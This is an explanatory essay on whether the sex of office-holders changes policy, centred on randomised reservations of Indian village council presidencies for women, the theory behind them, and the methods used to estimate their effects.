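# Does it matter who sits in the room? Evidence on descriptive representation, decisions and outcomes

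## What descriptive representation is and how it could change a decision

Descriptive representation is the presence in a decision-making body of people who share a group's characteristics, such as sex, race or caste. Many governments and parties promote it with quotas, which require a minimum share of candidates or members to come from a named group. In *Why Political Reservations?* (2005), Duflo reported that more than 30 countries had quotas for women in parliament in 2001. Supporters often defend quotas as a matter of fairness, and many also predict that a body with different members will reach different decisions.

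India's village councils make the prediction concrete. A village council, or gram panchayat, is the country's lowest elected rural government. It usually covers several villages and spends public money on wells, roads and community buildings. Under a constitutional amendment of the early 1990s, states reserve a third of council presidencies for women, so that only women may stand for them. Two neighbouring councils might have the same budget and much the same voters, and both might need a drinking-water pump and a repaired road but be able to afford only one. A man heads one council, and a woman heads the other because its presidency is reserved. Neither president has a veto, since the council decides by majority vote. States picked the reserved councils at random, which let Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, treat the policy as an experiment. By then, theorists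 had given good reasons both for and against expecting the two councils to choose differently.

### Standing for a group and acting for it

Much of the vocabulary comes from Pitkin's *The concept of representation* (1972), a work of political theory first published in 1967. A representative can "stand for" people, by resembling them or serving as their symbol, or can "act for" them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists Pitkin's four senses of the word. Formalistic representation concerns how someone gets the office and how voters can remove them. Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept the representative as theirs. Descriptive representation is the representative's resemblance to the people represented. Substantive representation is action by anyone that advances a group's preferences or interests.

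A representative can act for a group without belonging to it. In 1970 Birch Bayh was arguably the United States senator most sympathetic to the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes, and women campaigning for it worked through him. He gave those women substantive representation but not descriptive representation. A woman who holds a seat but never takes up anything that other women want gives them only descriptive representation. Whether sharing a group's characteristics tends to make a representative act for it is therefore a causal question that definitions cannot settle.

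Anne Phillips, a British political theorist, argued in *The Politics of Presence* (1995) that who sits in an assembly would often affect its decisions. Phillips (2000) restates the reasoning in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*. Representatives' sex or race would hardly matter if they only carried out programmes agreed in advance, but voters also expect them to deliberate, respond to events and sometimes defy their party. Representatives who use their own judgement draw on what they know, which depends partly on the lives they have led. An assembly drawn overwhelmingly from one group will therefore lean towards that group, even if nobody intends it. Phillips did not mean the presence of different groups to replace party programmes and competing ideas, and in a later conversation about the book, Asenbaum and Phillips again say that the two are compatible.

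Phillips also acknowledged that most quotas put more members of a group into office without making them accountable to that group. After the British election of 1997, the share of women in the House of Commons doubled to about 18%, largely because of the Labour Party's affirmative action. But the women elected for Labour had stood on the party's programme, so it was unclear what right they had to set their own views against the party's when the government moved to end special benefits for single parents.

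The American political theorist Jane Mansbridge gave a more conditional answer in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), which separated two jobs of an assembly. One is aggregation, or counting votes when interests conflict. A right-handed legislator who fears losing the votes of left-handers will vote for their interests. The other is deliberation, or working out what a policy would do and to whom, where first-hand experience is harder to replace. Mansbridge expected this experience to help most where a history of domination has left a group distrustful of outsiders, and where interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that an issue is too new for parties and candidates to have taken positions on it. She also argued that descriptive representation could show that members of the group are able to rule and make the state more legitimate in their eyes, even if no decision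 changed.

A case from 1993 shows what Mansbridge had in mind. Senator Jesse Helms attached an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, noticed it, argued against it and persuaded enough colleagues to reverse their votes. No campaign promise covered the matter, and without her the amendment would probably have passed unnoticed. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show two separate things a member's presence might contribute, which are spotting an issue and changing other people's minds about it.

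For deliberation alone, one member from a group might be enough, since an argument needs to be made only once. Mansbridge thought that in practice disadvantaged groups usually need more. Several members can develop ideas together, cover more committees and show the disagreements within their group. Some may also stay silent until enough other members of their group are present, an idea known as critical mass.

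A common objection to descriptive representation is that likeness is a poor guide to competence. Mansbridge answered that the risk depends on how members are chosen. A legislature drawn by lot to mirror the population might well have less political skill, but a quota or reserved seat that corrects a shortage of women need not lower skill unless women were scarce because they lacked the ability for the job. She took two other drawbacks more seriously. Reserving places for a group encourages "essentialism", the assumption that all its members share one nature and one set of interests, and voters may stop monitoring a representative who looks like them.

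### Why the office-holder might make no difference

In the best-known model of electoral competition, who wins office makes no difference to policy. In Anthony Downs's 1957 version, candidates want to win, and voters can rely on their promises. Suppose that five voters want policies at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a line from 0 to 1, and that each votes for the nearer of two platforms. A candidate who promises 0.7 loses to a rival who promises 0.6, because the voters at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all prefer the rival. The only platform that no rival can beat is 0.5, the position of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, so both candidates promise 0.5 whatever they privately want.

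Hessami and Lopes da Fonseca (2020) conclude in *Female Political Representation and Substantive Effects on Policies* that, under the median voter model, a politician's sex is irrelevant to policy. Reserving a presidency for a woman would change who held the office but not the provision of pumps or roads. Phillips, a theorist of presence, had conceded much the same about representatives bound by mandates. Her disagreement with median voter theorists is therefore less about logic than about how much freedom politicians have once in office.

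Chattopadhyay and Duflo, referring to the economist Ronald Coase, point out that free bargaining would also cancel the effect on public works. If villagers can strike any deal they like, the council still builds whatever is worth most to the village as a whole. Women receive direct payments because of their new power, but the choice between a pump and a road stays the same.

Osborne and Slivinski in 1996 and Besley and Coate in 1997 built models in which candidates cannot make binding promises. In these citizen-candidate models, any citizen may stand for office, though standing is a burden. Voters know what each candidate wants and vote accordingly, and the winner then does what he or she prefers. Voters can therefore influence policy only by choosing among the people who stand. If running is much harder for women than for men, perhaps because neighbours disapprove of a woman who campaigns,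 there may be no woman on the ballot. Reserving a seat for women then gives voters an option they did not have before.

### A formula for partial power

A village president does not rule alone, however. Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore add a second influence to the citizen-candidate model and write the policy that results as

x = αω + (1 − α)µ

Here x is the policy carried out, on a scale from 0 (the women's end) to 1 (the men's end). The office-holder's own preferred policy is ω (omega), and µ (mu) is the policy other powerful people want. These people may be a local elite that has captured the council or, on a more favourable reading, the village assembly or fellow councillors who keep the president in check. The weight α (alpha) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the office-holder gets her or his own way. Chattopadhyay and Duflo assume that µ lies nearer the men's end than the median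 voter's preferred policy does, since village elites are mostly male and men attend meetings more.

Suppose µ = 0.8, a woman wants 0.3 and a man wants 0.7. With α = 0.5, the woman produces 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 and the man produces 0.75. With α = 0.1, they produce 0.75 and 0.79, respectively.

| Office-holder's weight (α) | Policy under the woman | Policy under the man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
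| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The difference equals α times the distance between the two people's preferences, so a small difference can arise in more than one way. A difference of 0.04 can come from a woman and a man who want very different things but have almost no power, as in the table, or from two people with substantial power (α = 0.5) whose preferences are only 0.08 apart. These situations call for different remedies, but they can't be distinguished from the final policies alone.

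The formula also implies that reserving the seat for a woman can, under some conditions, bring policy closer to what the median voter wants, even if that voter is a man. If the median voter is at 0.5, a woman at 0.3 and a man at 0.7 are equally far from that voter. But with α = 0.5, the woman's policy ends up 0.05 away and the man's 0.25 away, because pressure from the elite moves her policy closer to the median voter's position and his further from it.

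Reservation can also backfire. In the model, if nobody stands, the village gets µ. A woman at 0.3 who wins office moves policy from 0.8 to 0.55 when α = 0.5, a gain of 0.25 for her, but when α = 0.1 she gains only 0.05. If running costs her the equivalent of 0.1, she will stand when α = 0.5 but not when α = 0.1. In that second case, no other woman who faces the same cost will stand either, since even a woman whose ideal policy is 0 would gain only 0.08. Reservation then leaves the decision to the elite. Chattopadhyay and Duflo observe that real villages always find a candidate, but that villagers often regard the president as a cover for someone else. They call such a figure a "shadow pradhan", after the title of the council president in West Bengal.

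The simple version treats α and µ as fixed, but either could vary. If α varies from person to person, the few women who win open seats will tend to be unusually forceful, while reserved seats will also attract women who have strong views but less ability to impose them. Evidence about one group may therefore mislead about the other. µ could change if villagers find a woman president easier to approach and more women come to meetings. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the policy of the woman in the example moves from 0.55 to 0.50, even though her own wishes and weight stay the same. The model also leaves out any wish for re-election, which matters where a seat is reserved for one term and open the next.

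### From a seat to an outcome

Duflo reduces the matter to three conditions, all of them necessary if reserved seats are to shift public goods towards a disadvantaged group.

For descriptive representation to change a decision, the group's preferences must differ from everyone else's. They almost certainly do for castes that live in separate hamlets, because a well in one hamlet is of little use to people living a kilometre away. For women, a difference is less clear in advance, because a husband and wife who could bargain perfectly would agree to support whatever is best for the household and divide the gains between themselves.

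The decision-maker's identity must also affect the choice in the group's favour. It would have no effect if politicians were bound by their campaign promises, as in Downs's model, or if α, the weight given to the decision-maker's own preferences, were zero.

Finally, the group must be under-represented without the rule. If women already won their share of presidencies, reserving some for them would change little, however much a president's sex mattered. A group may be under-represented because its members are reluctant to stand, parties do not nominate them or voters underrate them.

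These conditions suit an office with one holder. In a legislature, a jury or a company board the newcomer is one member among many, and the arguments of Phillips and Mansbridge about noticing, speaking and persuading carry more of the weight. Taken together, the two literatures imply six steps between holding a seat and changing an outcome:

1. Selection: someone from the group takes a seat that would otherwise have gone to an outsider. Election, quota and lottery bring in different members of the same group.
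2. Real power: the new member exercises the office in person. A proxy, meaning a relative or patron who exercises the powers that someone else formally holds, breaks the chain here.
3. Distinct preferences: the member wants something that the person who would otherwise have held the seat did not. An average difference between groups is no guarantee, since the particular women who reach office may think much as the men there do.
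4. Voice and agenda: the member raises the matter and gets a hearing. On an issue that nobody else has noticed, as with the flag patent, most of the effect may come from this step.
5. Votes or influence on colleagues: the member's own vote tips the result, or other members decide differently because of who is sitting with them. In a large body a single vote seldom tips anything, so influence has to do most of the work.
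6. Implementation: officials and contractors carry out what the body decided. A council can vote for a pump and the village can still go without water.

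## How researchers isolate the effect of who holds a seat

Swedish towns with more women on their councils spend more on childcare and education, according to work by Svaleryd that Hessami and Lopes da Fonseca review. The women may be the reason, but a town full of young working parents would probably elect more women and also want more nurseries, and a council of men there might have built just as many. Chattopadhyay and Duflo raise the same doubt about corruption. Countries with more women in parliament tend to be less corrupt, perhaps because women take fewer bribes or because less corrupt countries are more willing to elect women.

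Researchers can adjust only for differences between towns that someone has measured, such as income or age structure, and attitudes to working mothers are hard to measure. They therefore look for cases where something close to chance decides who gets the seat.

### Lotteries for reserved seats

Assigning seats by lottery comes closest to a laboratory experiment. In the Indian states that Chattopadhyay and Duflo studied, officials list a district's councils by an old serial number and reserve every third presidency for a woman. The numbers predate the policy, so villagers' preferences can't influence which councils are reserved. With enough councils, the reserved and unreserved ones will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If the reserved councils then build more wells than chance would explain, the reservation caused the difference.

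This method works only if officials follow the procedure. Chattopadhyay and Duflo rebuilt the list of reserved seats for their West Bengal district and found that it matched the actual reservations. Green, Singh and Sood checked the 2010 reservations in Rajasthan for *New Evidence on the Effects of Randomly Assigned Reservations for Women Leaders*. They found one district where officials had reserved for women only 1 of the 87 presidencies set aside for disadvantaged castes and tribes, when the rules called for about half. Their main analysis leaves that district out.

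The comparison also assumes that one council's reservation doesn't affect its neighbours. If open councils build wells because a reserved council nearby did, the gap between the groups will understate the effect. If all councils draw on one fixed budget, a reserved council that gets more may leave less for open councils, and the gap will overstate the effect. Green and colleagues think such spillovers are unlikely to matter much for their results.

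But even a perfect lottery assigns only the reservation rule, and some open councils elect women anyway. Suppose a state has 100 reserved and 100 open councils, 10 of the open councils elect a woman, and reserved councils build 4.5 more wells on average than open ones. The 4.5 wells are the intent-to-treat effect, the average difference between councils assigned to the rule and councils not assigned to it, regardless of who holds office.

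To get from the rule to the president, consider who would have won the reserved seats without it. Since the lottery made the groups alike, about 10 of the 100 reserved councils would have chosen a woman in any case. The rule changed the president's sex in the other 90. If all 450 extra wells come from those 90 councils, each has gained 5:

4.5 ÷ (1.00 − 0.10) = 5

The effect is therefore 5 wells per council that has a woman as president only because of the rule. In India the adjustment makes little difference, because women seldom win open presidencies. It would multiply Chattopadhyay and Duflo's estimates by 1.075 and divide Green and colleagues' estimates for the 2010 reservations by 0.903. The adjustment matters far more when a quota is weak. If a rule raises women's share of seats by only 5 percentage points, dividing by 0.05 multiplies the estimate, and any error in it, by 20.

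The division assumes that the rule does nothing in the 10 councils that would have chosen a woman anyway. This could be wrong, since barring men from the ballot might let a different woman win. The 5 wells also don't measure the effect of sex alone, because women in reserved seats are more often new to politics than men in open seats and have less chance of re-election. To examine the effect of re-election separately, Chattopadhyay and Duflo compared men in open councils who were serving a last term, because they knew their seat would be reserved next time, with other men.

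### Why open seats don't show life without the system

Chattopadhyay and Duflo also warn that open councils do not show what councils would do if India had no reservations. Suppose that every council would build 10 wells without reservations. With the system in place, the third of councils that are reserved build 16 and the open ones build 13, perhaps because male presidents expect to compete with women's records or because women have become used to making demands. Comparing reserved with open councils gives an effect of 3 wells, but the average council now builds 14, so the system has added 4 wells per council. If the reserved councils also built 13, the comparison would show no effect even though the system had added 3 wells in every council.

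The comparison can also err in favor of reserved councils. A man who knows he must step down may neglect his village, so the reservation system itself may worsen the councils that reserved ones are compared with.

Rotating reserved seats can also bias the comparison between reserved and open councils. When officials hold a fresh lottery at each election, past reservations are equally common in both groups, so their lingering effects cancel out. When half the seats are reserved and reservation strictly alternates, today's open councils are the ones that were reserved for a woman president last term. If wells built under that president are still in use, the comparison will understate the effect of reservation. Green and colleagues found that after 2010 parts of Rajasthan had mixed rotation with lotteries, in a pattern they could not work out.

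### Quotas that arrive at different times or at a population cut-off

To measure the effect of having a quota at all, researchers use the fact that countries adopted quotas in different years, and compare changes in countries that adopted one with changes in countries that had not. If health spending rises from 10% to 13% of the budget in a country that adopts a quota, and from 9% to 11% in one that does not, the estimated effect is 1 percentage point. This assumes that the share would have risen equally in both countries without the quota. But a country may adopt a quota because its women's movement is growing stronger, and that movement may also be winning money for clinics. Countries also often adopt quotas with a new constitution or after a war, when much else is changing.

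Researchers can also misjudge a quota's effect when they compare later adopters with earlier ones. Suppose a quota adds 1 point to health spending in its first decade and another point in its second. If one country adopts the quota ten years after another, both gain 1 point over the next decade, so the comparison shows no effect even though the quota raised spending in both. Researchers can avoid this by comparing new adopters only with countries that have no quota yet, but that leaves fewer countries to compare.

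A country may apply a quota only to towns above a certain population. If the rule starts at 5,000, towns of 4,900 and 5,100 people should otherwise be much alike, so a jump in women's share of seats or in spending at that size is probably due to the rule. The comparison fails if another law, such as higher pay for councillors, starts at the same population, or if mayors can adjust the headcount. It also provides little evidence about cities.

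A 2012 Italian law requires at least a third of council candidates to be women in municipalities of 5,000 people or more. In *Women on the Ballot and Women at the Polls*, Coman and Shair-Rosenfield used both this cut-off and the law's date to study turnout from 2008 to 2020. The date helps because a pay rule that already applied at 5,000 people can't explain a turnout gap between municipalities above and below the cut-off that opens only after the law. Spain's quota for local candidate lists also had population cut-offs.

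### Close elections

Most offices have neither a lottery nor a quota, so researchers usually use a close-election design, which compares places where a woman narrowly beat a man with places where a man narrowly beat a woman. They use narrow wins because chance events such as the weather may decide them, whereas a landslide reflects the preferences of the voters. Ferreira and Gyourko (2011), in *Does Gender Matter for Political Leadership?*, applied the design to American mayoral elections from 1950 to 2005, because women were more likely to run in some kinds of city than in others. They found no effect of the mayor's sex on the size of local government.

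Researchers rarely have enough exact ties, so they plot outcomes against the winning margin and fit one curve to places that elected men and another to places that elected women. They then measure the gap between the curves at a margin of zero. This method is called regression discontinuity, and researchers also use it at population cut-offs. It assumes that outcomes would change smoothly with the margin if the winner did not change at zero.

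The design also excludes many places. Alcocer, Skillman and Torres-Beltran, in *Female Mayors and Violence Against Women*, collected data on 1,476 Mexican municipalities, but the top two candidates were a woman and a man in only 611. In the standard checks, women were not significantly more likely to lose than to win at the threshold, and the places that women narrowly won resembled the others in population and schooling. In a placebo test, electing a woman in 2018 had no apparent effect on killings of women in 2010 or 2017, as expected, since both years preceded the election.

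Such checks can miss problems. Duzett's *The Composition of Power* examined 6,564 elections between a woman and a man for American city councils, county legislatures and school boards. At the threshold between winning and losing, the candidate whose sex was in the minority on the body was 1.9 times as likely to lose as to win. Women running for a seat on an all-male body were 7.4 times as likely to lose as to win. Women had the advantage on majority-female bodies, so pooling all the elections partly hides the pattern.

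If this result holds up, a place that narrowly elects a woman is more likely to have had many women in office already, and researchers could mistake their influence for hers. Duzett suspects that sitting members steer donations towards candidates of their own sex, but the evidence for this comes from a small sample and is not statistically significant. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing only elections to bodies with a similar share of women.

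### Marshall's objection

In *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?* (2022; published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2024), Marshall accepts that luck decides close races and cites tests from ten countries, but objects that a close race makes the districts alike without making the winners alike.

Suppose prejudice lowers a woman's margin by 4 points, each year of experience adds 2 points, and nothing else affects the vote. A woman who ties with a man must then have two more years of experience. If each year of experience produces one extra well, places that narrowly elect women will get two more wells than places that narrowly elect men, even if a leader's sex makes no difference. Marshall calls such offsetting traits "compensating differentials". They would arise even if women and men in politics had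 equal experience on average, because the researcher has selected close races, in which something made up for the prejudice.

Luck weakens the bias, since some women draw level through a lucky turn in the campaign and not through experience. Rewritten in other letters, Marshall's simplest model gives

estimate = T + g × (h ÷ b) × s

T is the true effect of the leader's sex, g is the number of wells a year of experience adds, h is the number of points lost to prejudice, and b is the number of points a year of experience adds. Setting prejudice aside, s is the share of the variation in margins that comes from experience rather than luck. In the example, g is 1, h is 4 and b is 2, so the bias is 2 wells if experience accounts for all of that variation (s = 1) and 1 well if it accounts for half (s = 0.5). The bias disappears if voters don't care about a candidate's sex (h = 0) or if experience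 doesn't affect the number of wells (g = 0).

For a trait that voters like, h is negative and the bias is reversed. If voters favour university graduates, the graduates who narrowly win will tend to be weaker in other respects, so the design will make a degree look less useful than it is.

The objection also weakens a common defense of the design, which is to show that the women and men who narrowly won had similar education and experience. Marshall points out that if voters are prejudiced, something must have offset the prejudice, so similarity on the measured traits suggests a difference in unmeasured ones. Adjusting statistically for the measured traits does not generally fix this. Of 126 published articles that used the design, 42 acknowledged that a politician's traits tend to occur together, but only 8 showed any awareness of compensating differentials.

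Bertoli and Hazlett (2025), in *Seeing Like a District*, reply that researchers should stop trying to isolate the effect of a trait such as sex. A close election identifies the effect of a district electing its female candidate instead of its male one, including the effects of all other differences between the two. They argue that voters and parties usually want to know this combined effect. The effect of a male politician "being" female, they argue, may not have a clear meaning, because it is unclear when his sex would have changed and whether he would still have run for office.

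Some theories can be tested using the combined effect of all the traits that differ between winners. Bertoli and Hazlett cite Fowler and Hall, who found that electing a Republican instead of a Democrat in a close race raised the chance of a conservative vote in Congress by about 40 percentage points. Whichever traits caused this gap, it would not exist if all politicians converged on the median voter.

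Alcocer and colleagues add that many compensating differentials are part of being a woman in politics. If only very capable women win office because of prejudice, their capability is part of how sex affects government. Chauvin and Tricaud (2024), in *Gender and Electoral Incentives*, give another reason why the effect of sex is hard to isolate. In their model, voters' bias can itself lead women in office to choose different policies from men, and Brazilian mayors' responses to COVID-19 were consistent with the model. A woman and a man with identical records might therefore govern differently because voters judge them differently.

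The two sides largely agree on what close elections can show. In a summary of the article, Marshall (2024) accepts that they identify the effect of a politician's whole bundle of traits, which is useful to a party deciding whom to recruit. Bertoli and Hazlett accept that the design can't isolate the effect of a single trait. They also found that 17 of 28 recent articles in three leading journals were inconsistent about which effect they had estimated.

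Women who win open seats may differ in other traits from women who win reserved ones, so evidence from open seats may be a poor guide for anyone considering a quota. Choosing the reserved seats by lottery lets researchers measure the combined effect of gender and the other traits of the women elected under the policy.

### Judges, juries and invented letters

Many courts assign cases to judges at random or by rota. Researchers can then compare similar cases that went to a panel of three men with cases that went to a panel with a woman on it. This works only if the court leaves the assignment to chance. It can fail if senior judges pick their cases, or if parties settle once they learn who will hear them. Random assignment also doesn't separate a judge's sex from the judge's other traits, including the politics of whoever made the appointment.

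Lawyers remove some of the people called for jury service, so the jury that sits is partly their choice. The pool called that day may still be random, so researchers can compare verdicts by the make-up of the pool. This gives an intent-to-treat effect, much as comparing reserved with open councils does.

In an audit experiment, researchers write to legislators as fictitious constituents and vary the name at random, so that some messages seem to come from a Black voter and others from a white one. A difference in reply rates shows that the sender's perceived race mattered, provided that the names don't also suggest class and that staff don't realise the messages are fake. But researchers randomise only the sender, so if Black legislators treat Black senders better than white legislators do, the explanation could still lie in their districts or their staff. Reply rates also don't measure what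 legislators do when making laws.

### Small samples, many outcomes and missing results

Chance still affects a study's estimate even when a sound design removes bias. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A study's power is its probability of finding a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. The smallest effect a study would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate, the usual measure of how imprecise the estimate is.

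The smallest effect a study can reliably detect shows how much a null result can rule out. *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026) tested whether Indian villages elect more women after a reservation for women ends. The smallest effects its samples could reliably detect ranged from 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. The study would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the 15 points or more found earlier in Mumbai, but it could have missed a gain of 1 point.

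Even very large samples can miss effects that matter. Green and colleagues counted completed public-works projects in 4,351 councils, which averaged about 52 each. The standard error on the effect of the 2010 reservations was about 1.8 projects, so by the same rule of thumb, the smallest reliably detectable effect was about 5 projects, or 10%. A change half that size would matter to villagers but could easily go undetected.

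Low power also inflates the findings that do reach significance. If the true effect is 1 well and the standard error is 2, only estimates of about 4 or more will count as significant evidence of a gain, so any such finding will be about four or more times the true effect. An implausibly large estimate is therefore a warning sign. *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, rejects a published claim that winning a close election adds five to ten years to an American governor's life, although the result was statistically significant.

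Testing many outcomes also produces false findings. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Green and colleagues describe an undergraduate thesis by Nilekani on reservations in the state of Karnataka, in which 6 of 286 tests were significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. Reporting only those six would have suggested that women leaders changed those outcomes.

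When researchers run many tests, one remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each. Another is to publish the list of tests before seeing the results, as Alcocer and colleagues did with their analysis plan. Chattopadhyay and Duflo instead combined several public goods in a single test of whether reserved councils invest more in the goods that women request more often than men do. Scattered increases in investment that didn't follow this pattern would not pass the test.

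These precautions don't help if a study never becomes public. If 20 teams each test for an effect that doesn't exist, on average one will find it, and a journal that prefers striking results may print only that one. Green and colleagues note that much of the research on village reservations is unpublished, and several of the studies that found little effect are theses or institute reports. A reader who looked only in the leading journals would think the evidence more favourable than it is.

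## Village council presidencies reserved for women in India

Most Indian states have formally had village councils since the early 1950s, but before the 1990s many states held no council elections and the councils did little. The 73rd Amendment to the constitution, adopted in 1992, required regular elections throughout India and gave councils the main responsibility for local development programmes. It also reserved a third of council presidencies and a third of ordinary council seats for women.

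A council serves about 10,000 people in 5 to 15 villages, according to Chattopadhyay and Duflo. It looks after public works and decides which villagers qualify for welfare payments. The president is the only full-time member and must keep office hours for villagers' requests and complaints. J-PAL, a research centre on poverty, describes presidents in Rajasthan as having significant power over the council's final decisions.

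Village councils get most of their money from the state. Chattopadhyay and Duflo obtained accounts from 40 West Bengal councils, where 30% of income came from a general infrastructure scheme. In principle, councils could divide this money as they liked among drinking water, roads, irrigation and buildings. Another 5% could be spent only on drinking water, and much of the rest paid for welfare and running costs. A president choosing between pumps and roads was therefore deciding how to spend about a third of the budget. Councils did not appoint government teachers or health workers, although those in West Bengal could open informal schools.

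West Bengal at first reserved only ordinary council seats for women. After the 1993 election women held 36% of the seats but only 196 of 3,324 presidencies, so in 1998 the state began to reserve presidencies too. Officials divided each district's councils into three lists: those that only a member of the scheduled castes could head, those that only a member of the scheduled tribes could head, and the rest. (Scheduled castes and tribes are groups that the constitution recognises as disadvantaged.) Within each list, they reserved the presidency of every third council for a woman, starting from the first council. At the next election they would start from the second.

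### Wells and roads around 2000

Chattopadhyay and Duflo studied two very different districts. Birbhum, in West Bengal, grows rice and had held council elections every five years since 1978. They studied 161 councils there, 54 of which had reserved presidencies. Udaipur, in Rajasthan, is poorer and much drier, and only about 5% of women there were literate. It held its first regular council election only in 1995. The researchers visited 100 hamlets in Udaipur, 40 of them in reserved councils. Every reserved council had a woman president, compared with 7 of the 107 open councils in Birbhum and 1 of the 60 in Udaipur.

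In the summer of 2000, the researchers visited two randomly chosen villages in each Birbhum council. In each village, they worked with 10 to 20 residents to map the wells, roads and other facilities, and asked which had been built or repaired since the May 1998 election. They repeated the exercise in Udaipur in 2002, again asking about the previous two years.

To find out what women and men wanted, the researchers recorded the requests and complaints that villagers had taken to the council in the past six months. A trip to the council office takes time, so villagers are more likely to make it for something they care about, whereas they may give a pollster the answer that sounds respectable. In both districts women asked for drinking water more than men did, which is unsurprising since women fetch it.

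Women asked for roads somewhat more often than men in Birbhum, West Bengal, where women did most of the paid labour on road works. Men asked for them more often in Udaipur, Rajasthan, where both sexes worked on the roads but only men travelled far from the village to look for jobs. If women presidents share other women's priorities, reservation should therefore have improved the roads in Birbhum and worsened them in Udaipur.

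The table shows each good's share of all requests for public works, followed by what reserved and open councils provided. The figures for water, irrigation and education centres are averages per village.

| Good | Women's requests | Men's requests | Reserved councils | Open councils | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal: drinking-water facilities built or repaired | 31% | 17% | 23.83 | 14.74 | +9.09 (4.02) |
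| West Bengal: villages with roads in good condition | 31% | 25% | 41% | 23% | +18 points (6) |
| West Bengal: irrigation facilities built or repaired | 4% | 20% | 3.01 | 3.39 | −0.38 (1.26) |
| West Bengal: informal education centres | 6% | 12% | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.06 (0.04) |
| Rajasthan: drinking-water facilities built or repaired | 54% | 43% | 7.31 | 4.69 | +2.62 (0.95) |
| Rajasthan: hamlets with roads in good condition | 13% | 23% | 90% | 98% | −8 points (4) |

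The evidence on roads is the most persuasive part of this result. If women presidents had simply worked harder than men, or had found it easier to get money from the state, roads should have improved in both districts. The evidence on irrigation fits less well, because men in West Bengal asked for it far more often than women did, yet reserved councils did not clearly provide less of it.

The size of the effects is much less certain than their direction. The 95% confidence interval for extra water facilities per village is about 1 to 17 in Birbhum and about 0.8 to 4.5 in Udaipur.

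Chattopadhyay and Duflo summarised the pattern with a regression. They put all the goods on one scale by measuring investment in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much open councils differ from one another. They then took D, the share of women's requests that concerned a good minus the share of men's, and estimated how much more a reserved council invested in that good than an open one:

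West Bengal: 0.23 + 1.63 × D

Rajasthan: 0.16 + 4.40 × D

If a good makes up 30% of women's requests and 20% of men's, D is 0.1, and reserved councils in West Bengal would invest 0.39 standard deviations more in it than open councils. If its share of requests were instead 20 percentage points higher among men, reserved councils would invest 0.10 standard deviations less. The coefficients on D, 1.63 in West Bengal and 4.40 in Rajasthan, are each about three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the regression covers only six kinds of good in West Bengal and four in Rajasthan, and a single unusual one could change the coefficients considerably.

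Chattopadhyay and Duflo concluded that women presidents built more wells because they were acting on priorities they already shared with most women in the district. If the reason had been that women found it easier to approach a woman president, the presidents should have built the most wells in villages where women had asked for them, and they did not.

In Birbhum, women took more part in council affairs when the presidency was reserved. They made up 9.8% of those attending village meetings in reserved councils and 6.9% in open ones. Women had brought a request or complaint in the past six months in 20% of villages with reservation and 11% of those without it. Reservation had no such effect in Udaipur, but women there already made up about a quarter of those at meetings.

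### Was it the president's sex?

The women in reserved seats might also have built what they did because they were inexperienced, poor or unlikely to be re-elected. In Birbhum, 89% of these women had never sat on a council, compared with 57% of presidents in open councils, and 46% lived below the official poverty line, compared with 28%. Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore used the reservation rules to find presidents of other councils who shared each disadvantage, and compared the women with them.

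To account for inexperience, the researchers compared reserved councils with open councils that had to choose a new president. The previous president could not return to these open councils because his home village was among the third where a separate rule allows only women to stand for the council. Reserved councils provided 8.44 more water facilities per village. To account for re-election prospects, the researchers compared reserved councils with open councils whose presidencies were due to be reserved in 2003, and the difference was 10.14. To account for poverty, they looked only at presidencies reserved for scheduled castes and tribes, where the men were not significantly richer than the women, and found a difference of 10.59.

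All three water estimates are close to the original 9.09, and the coefficient on D stayed between 1.54 and 1.63. Each test used fewer councils, so none of the water estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level, although the coefficients on D are. The tests make it unlikely that inexperience, poor prospects or poverty accounts for the whole effect. They can't rule out a smaller contribution from these factors, and the men in the first test had still sat on councils more often than the women.

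### Mixed results in other states

Later studies making the same comparison elsewhere mostly found smaller differences. Green and colleagues review this work, beginning with Ban and Rao (2008), who surveyed 106 councils in four southern states in 2002. Women there prioritized drinking water and sanitation more than men did, but councils with reserved presidencies provided no more of either than other councils.

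Gajwani and Zhang (2008), in *Gender, caste, and public goods provision in Indian village governments*, reached a similar conclusion about 144 councils in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. Women and men again wanted different things, but a woman president's preferences and knowledge had little effect on what her council provided. Gajwani and Zhang suspected that husbands were making the decisions. The one exception Green and colleagues mention is that schools received more attention under male presidents, in line with what male villagers wanted. In both studies, women wanted something different and did not get it, so the failure seems to lie in the steps after preferences.

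Rajaraman and Gupta (2008) examined the money that 780 councils in four states received from a national programme for rural jobs and infrastructure. Reservation had no apparent effect on total spending or on water, though it may have increased spending on the upkeep of buildings. In a study of 80 councils in Karnataka, Raabe and colleagues found only weak signs of an effect. Nilekani's thesis on the same state reports 6 significant results in 286 tests, which also suggests little effect, although its title describes the state's reservations as non-random. In a small survey in Maharashtra, Priebe (2017) found women more active in village affairs under reservation, but the only improvement in services was more bus stops.

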